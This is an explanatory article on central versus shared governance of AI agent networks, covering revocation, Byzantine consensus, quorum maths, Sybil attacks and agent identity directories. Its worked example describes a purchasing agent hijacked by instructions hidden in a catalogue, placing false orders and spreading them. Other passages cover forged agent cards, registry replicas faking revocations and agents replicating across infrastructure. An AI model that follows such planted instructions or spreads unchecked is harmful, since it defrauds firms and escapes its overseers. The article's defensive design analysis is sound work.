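# Central or shared control for the security of AI agents, devices and chips

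## What would central and shared control of AI agents and devices each look like?

Someone must decide who may join a network of AI agents and devices and what each participant may do. One body can make these decisions alone (central control), or several separate parties can make them together (shared control). The choice affects how easily an attacker could take over the network and how quickly anyone could stop a part that had gone wrong.

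An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions for a person or an organisation with little supervision. Ordinary software runs the model in a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out (by sending an email, querying a database or placing an order, for example), and the model uses the result to plan the next step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a single exchange with a language model. In a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 67% said their organisations used agents to automate tasks. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), responsibility for what those agents could access was fragmented.

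A connected device is a physical machine, such as a door lock, a camera or a delivery vehicle, that sends data or takes instructions over a network. An agent may run on the device or operate it from elsewhere. Agents and devices form a network when one of them can affect what another does or the information it has, for example through a message or a shared calendar.

Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. For example, an attacker can split a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent to the agent that receives them. Securing each member separately is therefore not enough, and some decisions have to cover the whole network.

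### Five decisions

Security depends on five of them:

1. Admission: which agents and devices may join, and under what identity.
2. Permission: what each member may do, and how much of that authority it may hand on to others.
3. Rules and software: which policies, protocols and updates the members run.
4. Revocation: whose permission to take part to withdraw, and when to stop a member outright.
5. Hardware: whose word to accept that a member runs on a genuine chip, with the software it is supposed to have.

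Practice on most of these is unsettled. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry how a company should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, and whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware. They also asked how a company can grant an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what the agent will do. NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

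The fourth decision matters because some members will be compromised, meaning that an attacker controls them or that they break the rules for another reason, such as a bug or a dishonest owner. Text alone may be enough to compromise an agent. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which someone plants instructions in a website, an email or a product review, and an agent that reads the instructions follows them.

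The fifth decision arises because security checks depend on one another. A supplier's server accepts an order because its digital signature is valid. It accepts the signature because a certificate links the signing key to a known firm, and it accepts the certificate because a recognised body signed it. The chain has to end at a component or key that other checks rely on but do not check, called the root of trust. On the Web, companies known as certificate authorities fill this role between browsers and sites, as Nottingham points out in *RFC 9518*, a 2023 document on centralisation and Internet standards. For hardware, the root is usually a key inside the chip. In remote attestation, the chip uses this key to sign a statement about what it is and what software it runs, which a distant party can then check.

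### Many machines, one authority

*SoK* (2018), a study of ledgers for voting systems, describes an authority as a single entity that makes decisions for some part of a system. A central authority is then a single body that can admit, authorise, update or stop members of the network on its own. Under shared authority, a set number of separate parties must agree to each such decision.

Who controls a system is a separate question from how many computers it runs on, though people often confuse the two. A large cloud company copies its services across many data centres so that a fire in one leaves the rest running. But Nottingham observes that such companies generally rely on a single codebase and a unified control plane, the system from which staff configure everything else. The company can therefore change every copy, and in principle an intruder with its administrators' credentials can too.

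In federated learning, many devices train a common model on their own data and send only their updates to a server, which combines them. Researchers often call the method decentralised because the data stay on the devices, but *Defining Decentralization* (Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri, 2026) notes that every device still depends on that one server. The paper also mentions the reverse case, in which the nodes of a cryptocurrency may all sit in one data centre.

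Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed counting both the physical computers in a system and the people or organisations that ultimately control them. His essay later appeared as FEE's *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*. The first count matters for accidents, and the second for capture and abuse. The Nakamoto coefficient is a more precise version of the second count. It is the smallest number of entities an attacker must compromise to gain control. Szeląg and colleagues object that it measures concentration within a blockchain, and that decentralisation in general is broader. That is fair, but concentration is what matters to an attacker who wants to seize a network. A service that one company runs has a coefficient of one, however many data centres it uses.

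### From a single operator to an open network

Under fully central control, a single operator makes all five decisions. Most agents work this way today, inside one company that owns them and the systems they access. NIST's planned project also starts this way, since Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of its first phase.

An operator can invite outside auditors, which lets other people learn about its decisions but leaves the operator in charge of them. It could still sign a malicious update, and the auditors would find it only afterward. A stronger form of outside oversight gives outsiders seats on the body that sets policy. For example, ICANN, which oversees the Internet's single directory of domain names, has representatives of governments, network operators and users. Nottingham thinks such bodies suit only very limited functions, and warns that the interests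 they govern may capture them.

In a federation, each organisation governs its own agents and accepts common rules for what passes between them. In email, for example, anyone can run a mail server and no operator can command another, although a very large provider can refuse a small one's mail and leave it little recourse. Reid and colleagues distinguish federations whose members agree the rules among themselves from those in which one mediating party sets the terms. Their example of the second kind is Amazon's marketplace, where sellers' pricing agents compete. Many organisations take part, but Amazon is a central authority for the decisions it reserves to itself.

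In a more shared arrangement, a fixed group decides by quorum, the number of members that must agree before a decision counts. The machines that record the votes also need a consensus protocol, a procedure for reaching one decision even if some of them fail. Matter, a standard for smart-home devices, already has something like this. Its Distributed Compliance Ledger lists the active and revoked root certificates used to verify makers' devices, and a home network can check the list before it admits a new lamp or lock. Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter Distributed Compliance Ledger*, a developer guide, says that members of the industry alliance behind Matter run the validating machines, and that two-thirds of these machines must approve a new entry. People also vote. According to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Distributed Compliance Ledger (DCL)*, one trustee proposes a root certificate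 and other trustees approve it.

However, the alliance appoints all the trustees and approves the software that the validating machines run. Admission in Matter therefore involves several parties, while one body decides on the software. Control of a network can be more central for some decisions than for others.

The form of shared control furthest from central control is an open network that anyone may join. Nobody keeps a list of members, so if each participant had one vote, an attacker could gain votes by enrolling ten thousand fake participants (a Sybil attack). Blockchains such as Bitcoin and Ethereum instead weight votes by a scarce resource, either computing work or money at stake. Agents in an open network share no identity provider, permission policy or audit trail unless somebody builds them. Zhu and colleagues want a common ledger to fill that gap, but they acknowledge that while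 it can show that an agent held a certain permission on a certain day, it cannot establish that the agent's reasoning was sound or its action safe.

### Cutting off a purchasing agent

Suppose a furniture maker's purchasing agent buys timber from a supplier's sales agent. Agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with suppliers on Walmart's behalf, though Reid and colleagues report that humans still negotiate for the suppliers. Now suppose the furniture maker's agent reads a catalogue in which an attacker has hidden instructions. It begins to place false orders and passes the instructions on to other firms' agents.

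The furniture maker can switch off its own agent if it notices the problem and is honest. The supplier can refuse the agent's messages. Neither can protect the other firms the agent deals with, so the network needs somebody who can revoke the agent everywhere.

Under central control, both firms have registered with one operator. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) writes in *Scaling Trust* (2026) that two people's agents that want to do business today would probably go through a shared platform that controls identity, rules and fees. SAGA is a detailed design of this type. It separates permission to contact an agent from authorisation of the requests that follow. Formal verification has confirmed its secrecy and authentication properties. However, *NostrAgent* (2026), a proposal for shared control, points out that SAGA has one Provider as its only root of trust.

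The operator would run something like the engine in *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which keeps a live record of users, agents, sessions and delegations and checks access requests against it. When the supplier reports the false orders, an employee of the operator checks the report and marks the purchasing agent as revoked. The agent's next request then fails, whichever firm it approaches. The record of delegations matters because the agent may have passed work to a freight-booking agent that also serves other customers. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme called VERA that withdraws one line of authority but keeps a shared agent reachable as long as another, independent line remains valid.

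This is quick but depends entirely on the operator. If the operator refuses to act or is offline, the purchasing agent carries on. The operator could also use the same power to expel an honest buyer that competes with it, or to admit an impostor.

Under shared control, seven organisations keep the register, for example two trade associations, two banks, a standards body, an insurer and a university. More than two-thirds of them, so at least five, must sign any admission or revocation. The supplier sends its evidence to all seven, and once five have signed, every firm that follows the register turns the agent away. No single organisation can expel an honest buyer, but any three can block the compromised agent's revocation if they refuse to sign, can't be reached or are also controlled by the attacker. Even if nobody blocks it, the revocation doesn't take effect until the fifth organisation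 signs.

| Arrangement | Who can cut the agent off everywhere | Who can prevent it | Who can abuse the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | The operator | The operator, or whoever controls or disables it | The operator, or whoever controls it |
| Operator with outside auditors | The operator | The operator, in view of the auditors | The operator, until the auditors notice |
| Federation | Nobody; each organisation bars it from its own systems | Each organisation, for its own systems | Each organisation against those it deals with; a very large one against almost everyone |
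| Seven organisations, five signatures | Any five | Any three | Any five |
| Open network | Nobody, unless the protocol provides for a vote | Holders of enough computing power or stake | Holders of a large enough share to win the vote |

### Capture, and the network nobody can stop

The damage from one purchasing agent is some unwanted timber, but two kinds of failure could be catastrophic in a network of hundreds of millions of agents, vehicles and machines.

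One risk of central control is that somebody captures the controller, such as an intruder, an insider or a government that pressures the operator. They could then send a malicious update to every member or revoke all the honest ones. Nottingham draws a parallel with Internet addresses, where a single government or company that captured their allocation could abuse the entire Internet.

The other is that part of the network becomes dangerous and nobody has the power to stop it, or nobody can use that power in time. Reid and colleagues' concerns include agent populations that replicate or capture shared infrastructure. There may be little time to respond. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite work in which malicious content spreads to millions of agents, and the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the population. If every infected agent infects one more at each step, twenty steps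 are enough to reach a million. A committee that needs a day to collect five signatures would be far too late to stop the spread.

A larger quorum makes decisions harder to force through but easier to block. If *q* members out of *n* must agree, then *q* dishonest members can force a decision through, and *n* − *q* + 1 can block one. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1. If the seven organisations raise their quorum from five to six, abusing the register takes six conspirators instead of five, but protecting a compromised agent takes only two instead of three. With a single operator, both numbers are one. The group can set different quorums for different decisions, perhaps two signatures to suspend an agent for a day and five to expel it, though a low quorum for suspension also makes it easier to harass honest members. Only a larger group can raise both numbers at once, and this helps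 only if its members do not all fail together.

If seven organisations all use servers with one company's processors, they share that company's flaws and signing keys, and a single fault there could compromise all seven at once (a common-cause failure). Chips may also help, because remote attestation lets one party check what another's machine is running. ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a programme of nearly £50m, is funding work on new physical roots of trust.

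## How can a group decide safely when some members are compromised?

The seven organisations that keep the register of agents need five signatures to expel an agent. This works only if they can agree on what they are signing, and a compromised member can prevent agreement by telling different members different things. For example, it might tell three of the others that it wants to expel the purchasing agent and tell the remaining three that it doesn't. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, a failure in which a member may behave arbitrarily, including by lying.

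### The Byzantine generals

The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease used a story about generals to analyse unreliable computers. Generals camped around a city must all attack or all retreat. They communicate only by messenger, and some of the generals are traitors. Lamport and colleagues reduced the problem to one commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

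Three generals can't decide safely if one is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, and then hears from Lieutenant 2 that the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. Lieutenant 1 must obey the commander if the commander is loyal, and so, unable to tell the two cases apart, must attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat after hearing "retreat" from the commander. A treacherous commander who gives the two orders therefore makes one lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

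A fourth general solves the problem. The commander gives an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what it was, and each follows the majority of the three reports. If one lieutenant is the traitor, the two loyal ones still have two true reports out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they end up with the same three reports and do the same thing. Lamport and colleagues proved that coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals.

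Signatures make the task easier. Lieutenants can't forge a signed order, and they will catch a commander who signs two different ones when they compare the orders they received. With signatures, Lamport and colleagues' method copes with any number of traitors, but the generals must be able to tell when a message has failed to arrive. On the Internet, a missing vote may mean a traitor or a slow connection, so practical protocols still need more than three members for every compromised one, even with signatures.

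### Why seven members can tolerate two

Suppose up to *f* of *n* members may be compromised. They may never answer, so the group must be able to decide after hearing from the other *n* − *f*. The quorum *q* can therefore be at most *n* − *f*.

It must also be large enough to rule out two conflicting decisions. Any two groups of *q* members share at least 2*q* − *n* members. If everyone in the overlap were compromised, they could sign both decisions, so the overlap has to be larger than *f*:

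2*q* − *n* ≥ *f* + 1

Substituting *q* = *n* − *f* gives *n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, or *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. Castro and Liskov (1999) reach the same bound with a different argument in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*. The *f* members who haven't replied may be honest but slow, so *f* of the replies may come from compromised members, and the honest replies must still outnumber them.

For the seven organisations, *f* is two and the quorum is five. Any two quorums share at least three members, at least one of whom is honest and won't sign two conflicting decisions. Six organisations would be too few because they would need quorums of four to carry on without two members, and two quorums of four may share only two members, both compromised.

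Many existing systems use a kind of protocol that takes fewer resources but guards only against crashes. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) presents one such protocol, Raft, which was designed to be easy to learn. In Raft, one server acts as leader and copies each log entry to the others. The group accepts an entry once a majority of servers hold it. A crashed server stops responding but doesn't send false messages, so two majorities need only one server in common. This means 2*f* + 1 servers can tolerate *f* crashes, so a group of five can tolerate two.

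Buchman, Kwon and Milosevic (2018), in *The latest gossip on BFT consensus*, explain why protecting only against crashes was usually good enough. Replicated services traditionally ran on three to seven machines in one organisation's data centre, where operators thought malicious behaviour too unlikely to plan for. A register of AI agents is a more tempting target. SAGA's designers suggested using Raft to keep the registry's single trusted Provider running through crashes. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, studied what happens if an attacker controls some of the Provider's replicas (the machines that keep the same records and run the same service), including the leader. The attacker can, for example, discard an owner's request to revoke an agent and send back a false confirmation, so the agent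 keeps running while the owner believes it has been revoked.

### One decision, step by step

Buchman and colleagues' protocol, Tendermint, tolerates Byzantine faults and has secured the Cosmos Hub blockchain since 2019. Suppose the seven organisations use it, with one vote each, to decide whether to expel the purchasing agent:

1. Proposal. The role of proposer rotates in a fixed order, so everyone knows whose turn it is. The proposer sends the others a proposal to revoke the agent, and they start a timer.
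2. First vote. Each member checks that the proposal meets the register's rules, for example that it includes signed evidence from the supplier. It then sends everyone a signed vote for the proposal, or a blank vote if no valid proposal arrived in time.
3. Second vote. A member that sees five first votes for the proposal sends everyone a signed second vote for it. It also locks on the proposal, which means that it will not support a rival unless it sees five first votes for that rival from a later round.
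4. Commitment. A member that sees five second votes treats the decision as final and updates its copy of the register.

The second vote protects a decision from being contradicted in a later round. After the first vote, a member that has seen five votes knows that no rival proposal can also get five in that round, but it doesn't know whether anyone else has seen them. If it acted immediately and the network then failed, the others might run out of time, start a new round and approve something else. Five second votes must include at least three from honest members, and all three have locked. A rival can then collect at most four of the five first votes it needs, from the two compromised members and the two honest ones that haven't locked.

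A compromised proposer gains little by sending out two versions. Suppose it sends one version to three of the honest members and another to the other two. Even if both compromised members vote for both versions, one gets five votes and the other only four. If neither gets five, the timers run out and the next member proposes. If that member saw an earlier proposal win five first votes, it proposes the latest such proposal again and attaches the round number. Members locked on something older can then check those votes and switch.

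Castro and Liskov's protocol, PBFT, has the same sequence of a proposal and two votes. It keeps the same proposer until the other members suspect that the proposer has failed, whereas Tendermint changes proposers every round. Castro and Liskov used PBFT to replicate a file server, which ran only 3% slower than an ordinary one. The slowdown can be much larger in other applications. In Laws and colleagues' tests, an agent registry with this kind of protection handled about 1% as many common requests as the original.

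In both protocols, the honest members run software that follows the rules exactly. AI models may be less dependable voters. Anand and Pappas (2026) found in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* that language models often failed to agree on a number, even when few enough were compromised for agreement to be possible.

### Safety, liveness and an impossibility proof

A consensus protocol must provide both safety and liveness. Safety means that the group never makes a wrong or conflicting decision, and liveness means that it eventually reaches a decision. Safety alone is easy to achieve, because the group can avoid bad decisions by never deciding anything.

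*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that if messages may take any length of time, no deterministic protocol can guarantee both that members agree and that they eventually decide. This is true even if nobody lies, every message eventually arrives and at most one member crashes. The other members can't distinguish a crashed member from a slow one, so they may wait forever for a member that has crashed, or go ahead and then receive a late message that would have changed the result.

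The proof first shows that the members' starting votes, each 0 or 1, don't always settle the result. If they did, each possible set of votes would lead to either 0 or 1. These sets can be listed so that each differs from the next in only one member's vote. Since some sets lead to 0 and others to 1, two neighbours in the list must have different results. But if the one member whose vote differs crashes at the start, the rest can't tell the two sets apart and must reach the same result in both. This contradiction means that for at least one set of starting votes, the result depends on the order in which messages arrive. Fischer and colleagues then show that from any unsettled position, some order of delivery leads to another unsettled position, and that this can continue forever without any message getting lost.

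Groups can still solve the problem in practice by assuming something about timing or by accepting a protocol that finishes with probability 1. PBFT and Tendermint use timing assumptions only for liveness, so safety holds however slow the network is. Tendermint guarantees a decision only after the network settles enough for messages between honest members to arrive within some fixed time. Nobody has to know that time in advance, because the timers get longer with each round.

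Castro and Liskov designed their protocol so that its safety does not depend on timing, because in two earlier systems an attacker could slow down honest members until the others mistook them for faulty ones and expelled them. Slowing a member down is generally easier than breaking into it.

As a result, a group that can't assemble a quorum stops making decisions. That is usually right for payments, where conflicting records of ownership would be worse than a delay. It works less well for a register of agents, because nobody can revoke anything while the group is stuck, and every supplier that checks the register still sees the compromised purchasing agent listed as a valid member. Emergency stops may therefore need a different rule from ordinary decisions.

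### One signature from five organisations

With a threshold signature, seven organisations each hold a share of one signing key, and any five of them can use their shares to produce a single signature. A door lock can then check that signature against one public key, instead of keeping track of seven organisations and checking five signatures whenever the register changes. ICMC's *Threshold Cryptography* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, says the parties do this without ever reconstructing the key, so no machine holds the whole key for a thief to steal. Standards are still at an early stage. NIST (2026) issued its *First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* in January, and the call's web page lists 24 preview talks for September and October.

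Threshold signatures make it harder to hold members to account. When members sign separately, anyone who finds two conflicting decisions can see who signed both. A combined signature doesn't show who took part, as Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi point out in *SoK: Design Choices in Tendermint BFT Consensus* (2026). The organisations could keep their separately signed votes for investigators and send devices only the combined signature.

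### One party posing as many

The limit of two compromised members in seven gives no protection if one attacker can register as five of them. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) found that a network with no central authority can't prevent this under realistic conditions.

One approach is to make every newcomer do something demanding, such as solve a hard puzzle. But an attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest legitimate member can pass as a hundred members. The whole network also has to run the tests at the same moment, or one machine can pass them repeatedly under new names. The other approach is to let existing members vouch for newcomers. If a newcomer needs *q* vouchers, an attacker with *q* identities can vouch for as many more as it likes. AI agents make the problem worse because copying a program takes almost no effort.

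The simplest remedy is fixed membership, in which a founding agreement names the seven organisations and nobody else gets a vote. Somebody still has to choose them, so the shared arrangement depends on one central decision. Douceur shows that such decisions are easy to overlook. A system that identifies its members by Internet address relies on ICANN, and one that identifies them by keys built into their hardware relies on whoever issued the keys.

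Open networks can weight votes by stake instead, as Tendermint blockchains do, so that splitting a deposit among a thousand fake members gains nothing. Decisions are then safe only if attackers hold less than a third of the total voting power. A member that provably signs conflicting votes loses part of its deposit. However, members can avoid this penalty by withdrawing their deposits and then signing a false alternative history that starts from a time when they still had voting power. A stake system also gives the most say to whoever has the most money, which seems a poor way to choose who can cut off other firms' agents.

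### Too many voters

Even with reliable identities, a network of a million devices couldn't have every member vote on every decision. In each round of voting, every member's vote has to reach every other member, which takes *n*(*n* − 1) deliveries. That is 42 for seven members, about 16,000 for 128 and a trillion for a million. Each device would have to receive and check a million signatures, twice per decision.

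Groups of about a hundred members can still reach decisions within a few seconds. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi report a test of Tendermint on machines in 16 cloud regions. When the group grew from 16 members to 128, throughput fell by 18%, from 535 to 438 transactions per second, and the average time for a decision rose from 2.14 to 2.53 seconds. Crashing 42 of the 128 members had a larger effect, reducing throughput to 164 transactions per second, with long waits whenever it was a crashed member's turn to propose.

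A large network can therefore pick a committee at random to vote for everyone. If most devices are honest, most of the committee probably will be too, and an attacker can't know in advance which devices to break into. The committee has to be large enough that it rarely includes too many compromised members. Suppose 20% of a million devices are compromised. A committee of 100 tolerates 33 compromised members, and the chance of drawing 34 or more is about 0.07%. If the network drew a new committee every minute, it would exceed that limit about once a day. A committee of 400 tolerates 133, and at the same rate the network would exceed that limit about once in ten thousand years. Each round of voting by 400 members would take about 160,000 message deliveries, compared with a trillion if every device voted.

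The odds of a bad committee depend heavily on the share of devices that are compromised. If that share is 30%, about 7% of 400-member committees will have a third or more of their members compromised. A network that relies on committees therefore needs to keep the compromised share well below the theoretical limit of one third.

The draw also has to be fair, so an attacker must not be able to influence it or learn the result early enough to break into the chosen devices. A verifiable random function can help by producing a random-looking number along with a proof that the member who drew it didn't cheat. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi describe a version of Tendermint that uses one to choose proposers. Nobody can predict the proposers beyond the next block, whereas in the standard version an attacker can look up the upcoming proposers and knock each one offline in turn.

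### Choosing the threshold for seven members

To choose how many of the seven organisations must sign, suppose each has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. The chance that at least *k* are compromised is the sum of C(7, *j*) × 0.05^*j* × 0.95^(7 − *j*) for *j* from *k* to 7, where C(7, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members from seven. With a quorum of *q*, *q* compromised members can force a decision and 8 − *q* can block one.

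| Signatures required | Chance that compromised members can force the decision | Chance that they can block it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Under 0.0000001% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 0.00001% |
| 3 | 0.38% | 0.0006% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.0006% | 0.38% |
| 6 | 0.00001% | 4.4% |
| 7 | Under 0.0000001% | 30% |

For decisions such as admitting an agent or accepting a software update, a wrong approval is usually worse than a delay. If five signatures are required, attackers have about a 0.0006% chance of being able to forge an approval and about a 0.38% chance of being able to block one. With a single operator at the same 5% risk, both chances would be 5%, so sharing the decision makes forgery about 8,000 times less likely and blocking about 13 times less likely. Honest members that are offline also count towards a block, so delays would be more common than the table suggests.

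An emergency stop is different because delay may be the greater danger. If any one member can order a stop, there is a 30% chance that some compromised member can halt everything, which could do serious harm in a network of delivery vehicles or factory machines. If a stop takes three signatures, the chance falls to 0.38%, and attackers would need five compromised members to block it. Three is also the smallest number that must include an honest member when two are compromised. PBFT uses the same number for a related purpose, as a client accepts an answer once *f* + 1 replicas have given it.

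This lower threshold is suitable only for orders that can't contradict each other. A restart should require five of the seven members. If three could order a restart as well as a stop, one group of three could stop the network while a separate group of three started it again.

The 0.0006% is the chance of forging an approval no honest member supports. Splitting the shared record takes only three compromised members, so the chance of that is higher, at 0.38%. The attackers show one version of a decision to two of the four honest members and a conflicting version to the other two, and delay messages between the two pairs. They sign both versions themselves, so each has five signatures. Half of the network's suppliers might then see that the register has expelled the purchasing agent while the other half keep dealing with it. The attackers can't use this to approve anything they like, because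 two honest members still have to find each version acceptable.

Voting for conflicting versions may also expose the three members. If the votes come from the same round, their signatures on both versions prove what they did, and a Tendermint blockchain can confiscate part of their deposits. If the votes come from different rounds, the signatures alone don't prove that anyone broke the rules, and Tendermint doesn't punish the members.

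### Secrets, false reports and shared flaws

Consensus does not keep records secret. Castro and Liskov acknowledge that a compromised replica may leak what it holds, and Laws and colleagues found the same weakness in their protected agent registry, which stores owners' email addresses and login credentials. If each of the seven organisations keeps a full readable copy, one compromised member is enough for a leak. The chance that at least one is compromised is 30%, compared with 5% for a single operator. Splitting the data into secret shares can protect it, but only if the replicas can do their work without reading it.

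The members can also agree on a false report. If the supplier invented the false orders to get rid of an awkward customer, all seven organisations might follow the protocol perfectly and still expel an honest agent. Lamport and colleagues explain that a protocol can ensure that every processor uses the same reading from a faulty sensor, but not that the reading is correct. They recommend using several sensors for important readings, such as several radars in missile defence. Similarly, the register could require evidence from more than one firm before it expels an agent.

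The calculation for the seven organisations also assumed that they fail independently. Castro and Liskov make the same assumption and list steps that would help make it true, including giving each member different software, operating systems, administrators and passwords. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog post about their paper, cautions that writing several versions of a program is difficult and that developers tend to make similar mistakes. Even a small risk of a shared flaw, such as one in a chip that all seven use, outweighs the risk of separate failures. If there is a 1% chance that one flaw compromises all seven at once, the chance of a forged approval is at least 1%, more than 1,600 times the earlier figure. Requiring all seven signatures would not reduce that 1% risk.

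## How can agents be identified and cut off without a single registry?

Five organisations can vote to expel the purchasing agent, but the vote has no effect unless suppliers learn of it and can recognise the agent. Programs usually recognise each other by their keys. The furniture maker generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Its agent signs messages with the private key, and suppliers check the signatures with the public key. A valid signature shows which key signed the message, but not who owns that key.

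### Certificates from a central authority

On the Web, a certificate authority supplies the missing link:

1. The furniture maker sends the authority its agent's public key and proves that it controls its domain name.
2. The authority signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to that domain until a certain date.
3. The supplier's software checks the authority's signature, using a public key it already holds, and then asks the agent to sign a fresh random number. Only the holder of the private key can do so, which means that a copied certificate is useless on its own.
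4. If an attacker later takes over the agent, the authority adds the certificate to a signed list of revoked ones, or answers "revoked" when the supplier's software asks about it.

Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, proposed a public directory of agents built on certificates issued by an authority. Anyone relying on a certificate has to trust the authority completely, because an authority that is dishonest or hacked, as the Dutch firm DigiNotar was in 2011, can certify an impostor. Even an honest authority's certificate may prove less than people assume, since the most common kind proves only that someone controls a domain. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, describe a payment agent that has to wire $50,000 to a supplier. An attacker registers a domain that resembles the supplier's and gets a valid certificate for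 it.

### Identifiers that the owner creates

A decentralised identifier is a name that its owner creates without asking anyone, linked to a document that lists the owner's public keys. The owner can replace a key and keep the identifier, according to *SoulAuth* (2026), so a stolen key needn't cost an agent its name. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about whoever holds an identifier. The furniture maker could use them like this:

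1. It generates keys and an identifier for itself, and another set for its purchasing agent.
2. A trade association inspects the company's papers and signs a credential stating that the first identifier belongs to the furniture maker.
3. The furniture maker signs a credential stating that the second identifier belongs to its agent, which may spend up to £20,000 a month on timber.
4. The agent shows both credentials to the supplier's sales agent, which looks up the current keys, checks the signatures and dates, and checks that nobody has withdrawn either credential. It also asks the purchasing agent to sign a random number.
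5. The supplier decides whether to believe the trade association.

The last step reintroduces authority. *AIP* (2026) points out that anyone can prove control of an identifier they created, but a verifier still needs some outside reason to trust it. Unlike with a single registry, each supplier can choose which issuers to trust. It could require credentials from both a trade association and a bank, so an impostor would have to fool both.

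Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted issuer of credentials for agents. The closest parallel they offer is Let's Encrypt, a free, automated certificate authority that helped make encrypted websites nearly universal. An issuer of agent credentials that reached that scale would itself be close to a central authority.

*AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that credentials, like a shared ledger, can't reveal whether somebody has manipulated an agent's reasoning. The compromised purchasing agent would pass every check above.

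### Who controls the directories

Agents also need a way to find each other. The simplest way is for each owner to publish its own listing. In A2A, a widely used protocol for messages between agents, the owner puts an "agent card" at a standard address on its own domain. The card lists the agent's skills and says where to send it work. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide from the foundation that hosts the protocol, describes an attack in which a forged card copies a trusted one and changes only the address for orders. Owners can sign their cards, but an attacker can sign a forgery too, so the supplier must separately confirm who owns the signing key. A2A has no standard registry. The Agent Network Protocol also uses listings on owners' domains and, according to its *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025), adds search services that index them.

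The second version of ANS, which Courtney and colleagues describe, puts a registration authority above the domain owners. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain and issues a certificate for one version of the agent's software. Any change to the software requires a new registration. Outside monitors can report suspected problems, but only the authority can revoke a certificate.

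Both designs depend on the domain name system, which has a single directory. ANS revokes an agent if its owner keeps failing to prove control of its domain, so anyone who can take away the domain can also take away the agent's identity. In *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents*, Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues (2026) still argue for relying on domain names more heavily. They estimate that everything needed to find and verify an agent would take 1,026 bytes, which fits in one ordinary reply from the system, while ANS needs several lookups. They work for Verisign, which runs the .com registry and would benefit from greater reliance on domain names.

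AGNTCY's directory spreads its index over many machines. It uses a distributed hash table, in which a formula turns each search term into a number and the machines with the nearest numbers hold the entries for that term. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello, Pandey and Polic, 2025) describes naming each record by a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents. Any alteration changes the name, so a bad machine can't edit a record unnoticed. It could still hide entries or return an outdated list. Signatures on records and client checks for outdated lists are both optional.

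ERC-8004 is a standard for registers of agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. Anyone can register an agent by paying a transaction fee, and the entry is a token that the owner can sell. The blockchain holds little more than a pointer to a file stored elsewhere. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to May 2026. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed any service. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) reports that registrations across 16 blockchains had reached 530,266 by September, with signs that people were registering in bulk to collect rewards.

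| Directory | Who can add an entry | Who can change or remove it | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A cards | The domain's owner | The domain's owner | With the web server, redirect orders |
| ANS v2 | The domain's owner, if the authority approves | The owner registers new versions; the authority revokes | With the authority, certify impostors until somebody notices |
| AGNTCY | Any publisher that hosts the record | Nobody can edit a record; its publisher can issue a new list without it | With one machine, hide entries or return old ones |
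| ERC-8004 | Anyone who pays the fee | The owner | With the owner's key, take over the entry; with one blockchain machine, mislead only those who rely on it alone |

A supplier that already has an agent's address and key can keep dealing with that agent after a directory removes it, so the network also needs a way to revoke credentials.

None of these designs is a settled standard. The ANS document was an independent submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, due to expire in October 2026. Version 1.1 of the World Wide Web Consortium's specification for decentralised identifiers reached the candidate stage in March. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) count two of the 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI or agents as final. The NIST draft by Booth and colleagues sets no rules.

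### Logs that expose a dishonest issuer

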